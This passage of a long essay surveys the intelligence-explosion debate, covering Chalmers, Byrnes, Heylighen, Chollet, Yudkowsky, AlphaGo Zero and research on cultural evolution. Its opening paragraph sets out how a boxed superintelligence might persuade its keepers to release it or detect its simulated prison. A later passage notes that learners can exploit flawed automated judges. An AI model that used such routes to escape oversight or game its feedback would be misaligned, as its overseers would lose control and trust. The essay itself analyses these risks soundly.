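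Chalmers then argued that nobody could build a simulated world that let no information in or out. Such a world would be pointless if people couldn't observe it, and observing it would let information out. A superintelligence that could talk to its keepers might promise to cure diseases or end poverty, or work out from human psychology exactly what would persuade them to release it. Even one that had only read human texts could learn to behave in ways that made observers let it out. The keepers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well, including any quirk in the simulation that hinted at a designer. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He recommended simulated worlds anyway, because they might hold weaker systems for a while and would be safer than giving those systems physical bodies.

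In this proposal people isolate the AI, and Chalmers expected this to limit its growth. The simulation's inhabitants could run no faster than the underlying computer allowed. Developers could save computing power by running the minds separately from the simulated physics, but inhabitants who examined their own bodies would then find no brains, and they couldn't enhance themselves unless someone gave them special access to their workings. Chalmers concluded that an explosion inside the simulation might be limited, at least on near-term computers, and that this might not be bad, since people could study the early systems without worrying about an explosion. The proposal therefore doesn't assume that the AI is self-sufficient, or that there is only one, since Chalmers imagined many systems in the simulated world, some of them creating others.

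All this supports Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet, who had accused the hypothesis's supporters of imagining a mind that could become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no "major technical voice in this field", himself and Bostrom included, who thought a mind could solve problems regardless of its surroundings. He also objected to Chollet's phrase "individual intelligent agents". He thought the word "individual" added nothing, because a hundred agents that behaved like one coherent agent would have the same practical effects as one.

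His denial is accurate, but he concedes little by making it, because someone could agree that every mind needs an environment and still think that a text archive and a few weeks of computing would be enough. The real disagreement with Chollet is about how much contact with the world a growing intelligence needs, and what kind.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, still defends the basement scenario, though he wrote that most of his colleagues now find it laughable. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a small group could produce superintelligence suddenly and with few resources by discovering a learning algorithm quite unlike those behind today's language models.

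Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. With this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. The design has to fit into a rather small genome, so he infers that its core is fairly simple. He also infers that nobody has found it, because simulations based on existing theories of the cortex do nothing comparable.

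He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computing that went into training language models in 2022. He thinks it might then take between zero and 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most, to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expected the new algorithm to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

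Byrnes's argument doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself. In Bostrom's terms, he expects recalcitrance to be so low once researchers have the right algorithm that ordinary human effort would be enough to reach superintelligence. He thinks an AI that could do excellent AI research would also be good at nearly everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten a period that was already short. He accepts a small project and small hardware but drops the self-editing that distinguished Yudkowsky's seed AI. His AI would still have access to outside information, and if asked about an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency, it would spend a day reading and trying out the code. It wouldn't need customers, because he expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has put the new kind of AI to much use.

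The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed answer, arguing that a worse version of any new method would come first. He expects someone with a far larger cluster to use a cruder version to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make its arrival more gradual. And a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, he wrote, but they took many years to develop. He put the chance of a true basement scenario at about 3%, defining it as a team with fewer than 32 leading data-centre chips going from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI.

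Another commenter argued that because natural selection works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate improvements, perhaps twenty. Researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre system, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a partial copy of the brain might do nothing that language models can't already do, in which case it would get little attention until it was almost finished. A third participant compared this to copying a modern steam engine part by part. Engineers developed the engine through cruder machines that worked, but the copy may not run until the last part is in place.

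That answer explains how a breakthrough could go unnoticed, but not why it would need so little computing power. Greenblatt's point about scale remains strong, because a large company could try the same half-finished algorithm on thousands of times more hardware than a basement has.

Byrnes's view of language models has also held up badly. He expected them to remain research aids, like a programming library or a search engine, because he thought learning from human text could not take them beyond existing human knowledge. But in Anthropic's speed test, Claude already rewrites training code, times it and tries again, which is closer to a researcher's work than anything a programming library does. There may still be a brain-like algorithm to discover, but it is now easier to believe that existing AI systems will do much of the work of discovering it. Byrnes had said in advance that this would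 hardly matter to him, since his concern was the world after the discovery. It does matter to the basement picture, because the discovery would then come from the industry that he expected a small group to surprise.

### From the basement to the data centre

Byrnes guessed in 2025, without a survey, that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence. The leading question did shift after OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model in 2023. Earlier discussion had centered on what a lone program would do with its own source code. Now the main question was what would happen when an AI company's systems took over the company's research, writing the training code, running the experiments and helping to build the next model.

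A commenter on *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* gave an example of this slower kind of foom. People and AI systems would make the first few generations together, each taking a few months and being less than twice as good as the one before. Better software might bring a total improvement of tenfold to a thousandfold before progress had to wait for new hardware. The commenter expected this to take 6 to 12 months and contrasted it with older stories in which an AI improves at least ten-thousandfold within days.

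Little of the single mind remains in this newer picture, since thousands of copies of a model may work alongside human staff, and several companies may be doing the same thing at once. Much of the isolation is gone too, because the companies depend on investors, suppliers and outside data. Self-sufficiency remains in a different form, because Chan and colleagues still concentrate on software running on a fixed stock of hardware, though that hardware now fills data centres. The difference between the two pictures also affects who could set off an explosion. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could eventually train his kind of AI, whereas people who focus on language models tend to imagine about five giant firms.

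Critics who refute the idea of a lone program that edits itself have refuted something few researchers still expect. Objections about experiments and hardware also apply to the newer picture, but critics who raise them have to show that even an AI company's enormous computing resources would be too little to keep the research accelerating.

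## Can a mind grow more intelligent without a world to act on?

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper, Francis Heylighen argued that a mind cannot become superintelligent by working on itself in isolation. Five years later Chollet made a similar case with different examples. Both still expected superhuman intelligence to emerge, Heylighen from a worldwide network of people and computers that he called the Global Brain, and Chollet from civilisation as a whole.

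### Heylighen's case for a body

Heylighen belongs to the school of embodied and situated cognition, which holds that intelligence consists in a continuing exchange between an agent, its body and its surroundings. Someone running to catch a ball watches how it moves and keeps adjusting her course instead of calculating its whole path in advance, so small errors do little harm. A mind with no senses or limbs would have to get everything right by reasoning alone, and nothing would correct its mistakes about the world.

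Heylighen also pointed to the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck", an old problem in AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge down as rules. The work was slow, and the specialists couldn't put much of what they knew into words. He thought living things avoid this bottleneck because their senses and movements give them a very high-bandwidth connection to the world, which a brain in a vat lacks.

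His remaining worry was about values. Any situation contains far more facts than an agent could consider, so it needs some way to pick out the ones that matter. Hunger, pain and curiosity direct animals' attention. A sealed-off program with nothing at stake might have no reason to follow one line of thought instead of another, and a faster processor would only let it consider irrelevant possibilities faster.

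The point about the bottleneck has held up worst. Language models learn an enormous amount from text without anyone writing rules for them. But people wrote that text after living in the world and experimenting on it, so a language model's contact with the world is secondhand, and the supply of such text is limited.

Chalmers replied in 2012 that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. He found Heylighen's point about values intriguing, but noted that Heylighen's only reason for it was that values require a rich environment, so an AI in such an environment would not have the problem.

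This reply defends Chalmers's argument, which never depended on isolation, but it lengthens the timetable. He allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with an environment, beyond the time needed to simulate the brain. That still fits his loose deadline of "within centuries". The reply is less useful to someone who expects years of progress in months, because a robot has to wait for events in the real world, and a simulated world follows only the rules its programmers knew how to write.

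### Do closed loops settle down?

Heylighen also gave a mathematical reason for doubt. A system that improves itself without new input applies the same process again and again to its own output. He expected such a process to approach a fixed point, meaning a value that the process leaves unchanged. In his example, one starts with 100 and keeps taking the square root:

100 → 10 → 3.16 → 1.78 → 1.33 → 1.15 → 1.07 → 1.04 → …

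The numbers approach 1, where they stop changing because the square root of 1 is 1. Starting from a million gives the same result after a few more rounds.

The example illustrates Heylighen's conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the outcome depends on which function one repeats. Squaring also leaves 1 unchanged, but any number even slightly above 1 grows without limit when squared repeatedly. Starting from 1.1, the result is 1.21 after one round, about 21 after five and nearly 200,000 after seven. Taking the square root of 1.01 roughly halves its distance from 1, while squaring it roughly doubles that distance. To apply the example to AI, Heylighen would have to show that self-improvement behaves like a square root, with each gain producing a smaller one. Whether it does is the same question as in the dispute over the proportionality thesis, which arithmetic can't settle.

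In the same symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem that each gain in intelligence might be smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that his definitions ruled this out, since they required each new system to exceed the previous one by at least some fixed amount. A critic could still deny that anyone could build the next system in such a series, and Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument against this.

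Theorists have since made similar but more rigorous arguments than Heylighen's. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an argument that a language model training on its own output can't improve without limit unless it keeps receiving some outside signal or gains a way of building symbolic models. Another result shows, under certain modelling assumptions, that a system can't revise itself into a higher computational class, one that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. The survey concludes that, in theory, a system can refine itself only up to a limit without new external resources.

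These results support Heylighen's view that there is a limit, but they don't show that it is near the human level. Chalmers had already argued, in reply to another critic, that if human brains do nothing an ordinary computer couldn't, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to one computational class, and a system could become vastly more intelligent without leaving that class.

### Chollet's octopus

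Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation. It began with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that someone must predict the third flip of a coin from the first two. Each pair of flips can be followed by either heads or tails, so any rule for predicting the third is right for exactly four of the eight possible sequences. Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

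He then imagined putting a newborn human brain in an octopus's body. He doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive for more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in assumptions about hands that grab and a mouth that sucks. He also wrote that feral children, who grow up outside human society, can't acquire language or human behaviour afterwards. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its outstanding problems, which he thought they would do if the brain were what mattered.

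The theorem is the weakest part of this argument. It treats every sequence as equally likely, which would be true only in a world without regularities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it trivial and was annoyed to see anyone use it to draw conclusions about AI. Chollet himself later narrowed the point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), acknowledging that the tasks that matter in our universe are far from evenly spread over all possible problems.

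Chollet kept the claim that human intelligence is specialised, and gave better evidence for it. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, which resembles the navigation their ancestors had to do. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. Yet in the same paper he writes that there is no reason in principle to think human efficiency is an upper bound, and that engineers might build systems that generalise better than people or over a broader range of tasks. By 2019, then, his argument implied that any intelligence has a limited scope, but it no longer gave much reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

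### One rule for many coins

Yudkowsky had answered the theorem in detail in his 2017 reply to Chollet. He used a rule for predicting coin flips known as Laplace's rule of succession. The coin may be biased, and at the start every degree of bias seems equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

This gives 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The table compares it with a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73%, assuming that each coin lands heads exactly the expected number of times in the first 100 flips.

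| Coin | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Lands heads 73% of the time | 73% | 72.5% |
| Lands heads 7% of the time | 73% | 7.8% |
| Lands heads half the time | 73% | 50% |
| Strictly alternates heads and tails | 73% | 50% |

The fixed rule is slightly better for the one coin it suits and badly wrong about the others. Laplace's rule adapts to any constant bias without assuming a particular one at the start. It fails on the alternating coin, but a person would soon notice the pattern and predict every later flip, so a person is a more general predictor. Yudkowsky adds an ideal method called Solomonoff induction, which covers every pattern that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It would be more general than a person, although no real computer could run it.

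None of these methods would help if every sequence were equally likely, because even a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. In our world, past events help predict future ones, and the same physical laws hold in very different places. Yudkowsky remarks that this is why people can function on the Moon, even though natural selection never prepared them for it.

He treats the octopus the same way. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn to control a new body, or it might only start with a strong bias. Either way, he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. He doesn't think it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use such a body.

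On feral children, Yudkowsky replies that human infants have always had other people around them, so there was no selection for brains that develop normally without company. The harm that isolation does to a child therefore doesn't show how much information a mind has to get from others. Feral children are a poor comparison for AI anyway, because developers train language models on a large part of what humanity has written.

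The argument from IQ is stronger, but Yudkowsky says that human brains are too alike to show what a very different mind could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and it is unlikely to have contained complex new machinery. If an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to build the ability up. It is therefore unsafe to infer the limits of intelligence from the most gifted people.

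Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gave Chollet more credit in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that intelligence alone is seldom enough to give someone great influence, and mentioned William James Sidis, an American prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in routine office jobs. But Barak rejected Chollet's view that scientific progress is linear, because better tools keep helping scientists make further tools. Sidis is a good counterexample to the idea that a clever mind automatically gains power, but a much weaker one to the idea that a cleverer AI researcher would do better AI research.

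Yudkowsky's coin example shows that one method can be general, but not that a mind can do without the world. Laplace's rule estimates a coin's bias from its flips, and without any flips the estimate would stay at 50%. Yudkowsky accepts that every general learner needs some experience, and objects only to the inference that it must need a lot.

How much data a mind needs from the world depends on the problem. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 flips is typically off by about four percentage points. Cutting the error to a tenth of that takes about 10,000 flips. A superintelligence could not reduce the error by studying the same 100 results for a year. It might think of a better test, such as measuring how the coin's weight is distributed, but it would need access to the coin to carry it out.

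### A program alone with a Go board

Yudkowsky's best evidence that experience can be easy to get was AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by studying thousands of human games. The new program began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The network identified promising moves and estimated who would win, and the search used this information to choose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Each round helped only a little, but there were millions of games. After three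 days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Along the way it rediscovered many of the standard corner openings that human players study, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. Given only the rules of each game, *AlphaZero*, a more general version, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, according to its developers' paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

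*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that these programs started with some human knowledge, which their designers built in. For example, AlphaGo Zero's designers used the fact that rotating the board doesn't change what a Go position means, which isn't true in chess. This was a small help compared with human games, which the program did not learn from.

AlphaGo Zero is awkward evidence for both sides. It was a closed loop that became far stronger than human experts, which Heylighen's square-root example would not lead anyone to expect. But its gains slowed. It took 36 hours to pass a version of AlphaGo rated about 3,700, and 40 days to reach a little over 5,000. If its rating was approaching a fixed point, that point was far above the ratings of the best human players.

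It also learned the way Heylighen recommends, by acting, seeing what happened and correcting itself, but its whole world fitted inside a computer. The rules of Go are short and complete, so a program that has them can determine who won any game without outside information. The rules also supplied the values that Heylighen thought a sealed mind would lack, since they define winning.

Chollet's 2019 paper makes a good objection to treating such programs as intelligent. He argues that with unlimited practice, even a crude system that looks up the most similar situation it has seen and copies the response can become skilled at almost any game. He proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and a program that needs millions of games does badly by that standard. For an intelligence explosion, though, inefficient learning matters only where practice takes a lot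 of time or resources, and AlphaGo Zero got its thousands of years' worth of practice in days.

Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a future "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass human reasoning in the same way. One reason to doubt this is that nobody has a complete set of rules for the real world, or a program that can score the quality of reasoning in general.

### Answers that a computer can check

Developers have extended the method to subjects where a program can score the results. Chan and colleagues describe how recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed.

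Suppose a developer gives a model a programming problem and a set of tests that a correct solution must pass. The model writes 20 solutions, and 3 pass. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to reason as it did in those 3 and less likely to reason as it did in the other 17. If all 20 had failed, there would have been no success to reinforce, so the developer needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time. As the model improves, it can start learning from harder problems. A person has to supply the problems and the tests, but doesn't have to show the model how to solve anything.

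Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argued that an agent in a closed system, where nobody supplies anything after the start, can master any capability under three conditions. It needs feedback that is informative and stays aligned with what its makers want, broad enough experience, and enough computing power.

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrated this with an imaginary system that contains a language-using agent, a program that checks proofs, and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a point for every new proof that passes the check. It can also propose smaller results, prove them and store them for later use. As its stock of proved results grows, it can tackle harder statements, and it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

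In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. A system therefore doesn't need a body to do difficult mathematics. But current models learn from centuries of human mathematics, so these results don't show that a system could reach this level from the axioms alone, the way AlphaGo Zero mastered Go from its rules.

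Mathematics is also the most favourable case for a sealed system. A proof follows from its assumptions, so a system that has the assumptions and a checker needs only to search well. It can discover what the equations of fluid flow imply without observing a fluid, but finding out how closely they describe real water requires measurements.

Schaul acknowledges that his example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. In other subjects, a closed system has to judge its work by an internal stand-in for what people want, such as a second model trained to imitate human ratings. A learner can exploit the flaws in such a judge and get high scores for bad work. Schaul observes that feedback can correct the learner's behaviour, but the system has no way to correct the feedback. This is a more precise version of Heylighen's worry about values. The sealed system has a goal, but it may drift away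 from anything useful without detecting the drift.

### Waiting for cells to grow

Progress in biology may have to wait for feedback from the real world. An AI can go through about 52,000 rounds of trial and correction in a year if each round is a ten-minute software test, but only 52 if each round requires growing cells for a week. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but it still has to wait a week for their results before it can use them to design the next ones.

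Noise makes the problem worse in experiments on living things, where the same treatment often helps one patient and not another. When the effect is small, even the most intelligent researcher needs many patients to detect it.

Better reasoning can still save a great deal of laboratory work. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI might "crack the protein folding problem", meaning work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, largely did this in 2020 for single proteins, and biologists can now look up in seconds a structure that might once have taken months to determine. AlphaFold shows how much a program can extract from existing data, but it had to learn from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

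AI research is unusual among the sciences because so much of what it studies is already inside the data centre, and AI agents can test their changes there. A group of such agents would have a world of chips and software to act on, and that may be all they need to get better at building AI.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues built this possibility into their economic model. They separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capabilities help find the next ones.

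In this model, algorithmic progress becomes self-sustaining only if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further improvements by more than 1%. Part of this effect is direct, because existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and the rest comes through narrow capabilities. If the direct effect is 0.4% and the effect through narrow capabilities is 0.7%, the total is 1.1% and algorithmic progress accelerates. Broad capabilities don't enter into the calculation, so the system could keep getting better at designing AI while its ability to run a hospital hardly changed.

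Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each algorithmic gain improves them. If each doubling of efficiency took half as long as the one before but improved broad capabilities only half as much, those capabilities would improve at a steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this could happen if a shortage of data held back broad capabilities. They note that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, and that this may not carry over to practical work.

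They don't claim that the division is clean. A narrow acceleration could plausibly include much of mathematics, most coding, and other work that is easy to verify. It would have real economic effects, but it would be very uneven. Chalmers had foreseen this possibility when he allowed that programming ability might explode while the ability to make peace did not.

Some AI research is hard to verify. A developer can quickly measure whether a change makes a finished model run faster. Learning whether a new architecture, the basic layout of a neural network, is better takes far more resources. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with the first kind of work, which could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls when the easy gains run out. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

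A narrow acceleration could still help other fields. If AI researchers working inside a data centre found a training method that needed far fewer examples, biologists could use it to learn more from experiments they had already done, and perhaps to choose the next one. Cells would take just as long to grow, but the laboratory might need to grow fewer.

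## Does intelligence grow in individual minds or in civilisations?

Chollet argued in 2017 that every intelligence needs a suitable situation and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people. If he is right, an AI that improved only its own mind would improve a small part of the system that solves problems.

### Chollet's argument from civilisation

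Chollet gives the example of a highly gifted person born 10,000 years ago. She would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, and nobody would have taught her to read. She could not have become a physicist, however good her brain was. Chollet concludes that our brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

He applied the same reasoning to the design of AI. In his essay, quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2018), he observed that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence. Civilisation as a whole might build a superhuman AI, but he expected that AI to be no more able than any person to build a better one by itself. It would be one more contributor to a civilisation that had been improving itself for thousands of years, at what he considered a roughly linear pace. He wrote that physics advanced about as much from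 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

Billions of people have lived without building a mind smarter than their own, which is only weak evidence that no individual could. Nearly all of them lived before computers, so they never tried to build AI. Chollet is surely right that nobody could do it alone from nothing. But an AI designing its successor would start with the chips, code and textbooks that civilisation had already produced, and would only have to take the next step.

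In his 2017 reply, Yudkowsky wrote that Chollet's conclusion seemed to rest on a general rule that no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilisation has. Chess and Go programs were already exceptions, so Chollet needed to explain why designing AI is different. One possible answer is that AI research is harder to score than Go, but Chollet didn't give that reason.

Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He took the result as evidence that human minds combine badly, presumably because speech is a slow way to exchange thoughts. But the game tests only one kind of collective. A crowd can't easily divide up the choice of a single chess move, while researchers can run different experiments at the same time. Kasparov had also learned from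 generations of earlier players, so both sides had the accumulated knowledge that Chollet had in mind.

Chollet's boldest claim was that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose minds ran 1,000 times as fast while their computers ran at normal speed. He guessed that AI might then progress 50 times as fast, whereas Chollet's claim implies that progress would hardly speed up.

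Chollet's own explanation of linear progress also counts against this claim, because it relies on the limits of human brains. He wrote that as science grows, researchers need longer training and work in ever narrower fields. Yudkowsky added that nobody can copy knowledge into a newborn child, so each child has to start from scratch. He broadly accepted that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but cited the exponential growth of the world economy as proof that self-improving systems need not progress linearly.

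### The ratchet and the collective brain

Researchers who study cultural evolution describe more precisely how groups come to know more than their members. The psychologist Michael Tomasello called the basic process the "cultural ratchet", after the toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction. Evans and colleagues explain that knowledge accumulates over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. For example, a student can learn in a year the calculus that mathematicians took centuries to develop.

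The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna call a population that learns in this way a "collective brain". Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, write that Henrich thinks people can live in so many habitats because of the products of cumulative culture, not because individuals are intrinsically clever. Yong (2013), in *United We Improve*, quotes him as saying that "it's better to be social than smart" for producing complex tools.

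A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows why numbers might matter. Each new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few may end up better, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. In the notation of Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, the average skill changes in each generation by:

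−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is the average loss in copying, β measures how widely the learners' results vary, and N is the number of people who can learn from one another. If α is 5 and β is 1, skill holds steady in a population of about 83, grows in a larger one and declines in a smaller one. A harder skill, with an α of 7, needs about 616 people to hold steady. Because the formula uses the logarithm of N, going from 1,000 people to 10,000 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

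Henrich used the model to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Mesoudi, in *Model 9*, an online tutorial, illustrates the idea with fishhooks, which are hard to make. Where only a few people know how to make them, the skill easily dies out, however clever those people are.

### Do larger groups keep more skills?

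In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested the idea on 366 students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, with about a dozen groups of each size. In a computer game, the students first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a fishing net, which was harder to make but worth more. Each student then made these objects individually over a series of rounds. Between rounds, students could see the scores of the others in their group and study one person's method step by step. By the last round, eight of the pairs were making only arrowheads, compared with five groups of four, two groups of eight and one group of sixteen.

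Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that a group of sixteen is more likely than a pair to include somebody who still makes nets. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a lone player would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads at the end. Two such players would both do so 64% of the time, but sixteen would all do so less than 3% of the time.

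Numbers alone could therefore explain the result. Derex answered that theorists expect group size to work mainly in this way. Individual players in larger groups also made nets somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that big groups are better at keeping difficult skills, but not that they make their members more skilful.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether learners benefit from having more people to copy. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes one by Muthukrishna and colleagues in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots, and did markedly better with five people to learn from than with one. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result from a paper-plane experiment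 with 543 students. Some of the students studied planes by one, two or four members of the previous "generation" before building their own. Over eight generations, flights became 1.2 metres longer when each student had one plane to study, but did not improve when there were two or four.

The students had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, and Fay and colleagues suspect that this overloaded their memories. In Muthukrishna's experiment, learners could see the scores and concentrate on the best example. Having more people to learn from seems to help when learners can tell whom to copy.

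Evidence from past societies is just as mixed. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that archaeologists know of only one type of tool that the Tasmanians stopped making, the bone point. Making one was easy and involved breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

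Vaesen and colleagues also looked for studies that compared population size with at least one other influence on the complexity of a society's culture. They found eight, and only two supported population size as an influence. In four of the others, complexity correlated only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail.

Henrich and colleagues replied that many of these studies had counted the wrong people, because the model concerns everyone who shares information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may therefore belong to a much larger group than a census suggests. They also denied that the model needs everybody to copy the best performer. If learners usually copy their parents and only occasionally copy the best performer, skill changes more slowly but the break-even population stays the same.

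The point about censuses is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because archaeologists can rarely measure how much information prehistoric groups exchanged. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that the hypothesis may fit farmers and herders better than hunter-gatherers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who can practise one difficult craft instead of learning many, so how a society divides its work may matter more than its size.

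### Do brains and culture compete or multiply?

All these societies consisted of humans. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have never developed anything like a science. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none has learned to hold a conversation or do algebra. The comparison shows that culture is not enough by itself, though it can't settle Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about where the human advantage came from. As far as anyone knows, only human brains could start the accumulation of knowledge that led to science. Yudkowsky asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't equally prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, whose intelligence also depends on their situation.

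The archaeological record suggests that brains alone were not enough to produce complex technology. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, note that major increases in technological complexity came well after anatomically modern humans appeared. Vaesen (2012), in *From individual cognition to populational culture*, argues that human tool use reflects superior cognitive ability, but concedes that individual abilities do not fully explain cumulative culture.

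Derex and Boyd designed an experiment that varied reasoning and culture separately. Players had 45 minutes to combine six raw materials into tools and use the tools to make totem poles. Totem poles that required more inventions were worth more. Some people played alone. Others played in groups of six and could see one another's inventions and how to make them. Bots that tried combinations at random also played, alone and in groups of six. The table gives the mean scores.

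| Players | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Being in a group roughly doubled the bots' score but multiplied the people's score by eight. The groups of people would have scored about 229 if the benefits of reasoning and of being in a group had added up, and about 351 if they had multiplied. The groups actually scored four times the higher figure.

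The exact ratios depend on the scoring, which gave very large rewards for complicated totems. Random bots are also poor stand-ins for apes or early humans. A group of six did six times as much work as a lone player in the same 45 minutes. Nobody played alone for four and a half hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether one person with six times as long could have matched a group. That comparison would have been more relevant to the prospects of a single, very fast mind.

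If brains and culture do multiply each other's effects, Chollet's observations about civilisation don't support his conclusion. A modern engineer can do more than an equally gifted person of 10,000 years ago because culture has grown. But a better brain could draw on the same culture, and might well get more out of it. People's brains 10,000 years ago were much like ours, so nearly all the growth since then has come from culture. AI could improve the minds as well, and no technological civilisation has yet acquired much better minds.

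### The Global Brain and the growing city

Heylighen thought that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a distributed form, such as the worldwide network he called the Global Brain. He compared the links of the web to the connections between neurons. If helpful links grow stronger with use, the network gets better at directing each problem to the person or program that can solve it, though no member understands the whole network. The people in the network also supply the senses and experience that a sealed-off AI would lack.

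The hardest part of this proposal to defend is the claim that only a distributed system can be superhuman. A working Global Brain would prove that a distributed system can be, but it wouldn't rule out a smaller and more concentrated one.

Evans and colleagues trace a similar idea through earlier intelligence explosions, none of which, in their account, upgraded individual brains. Language let people start accumulating knowledge across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored social intelligence in institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, so the accounting system was in a practical sense more intelligent than he was.

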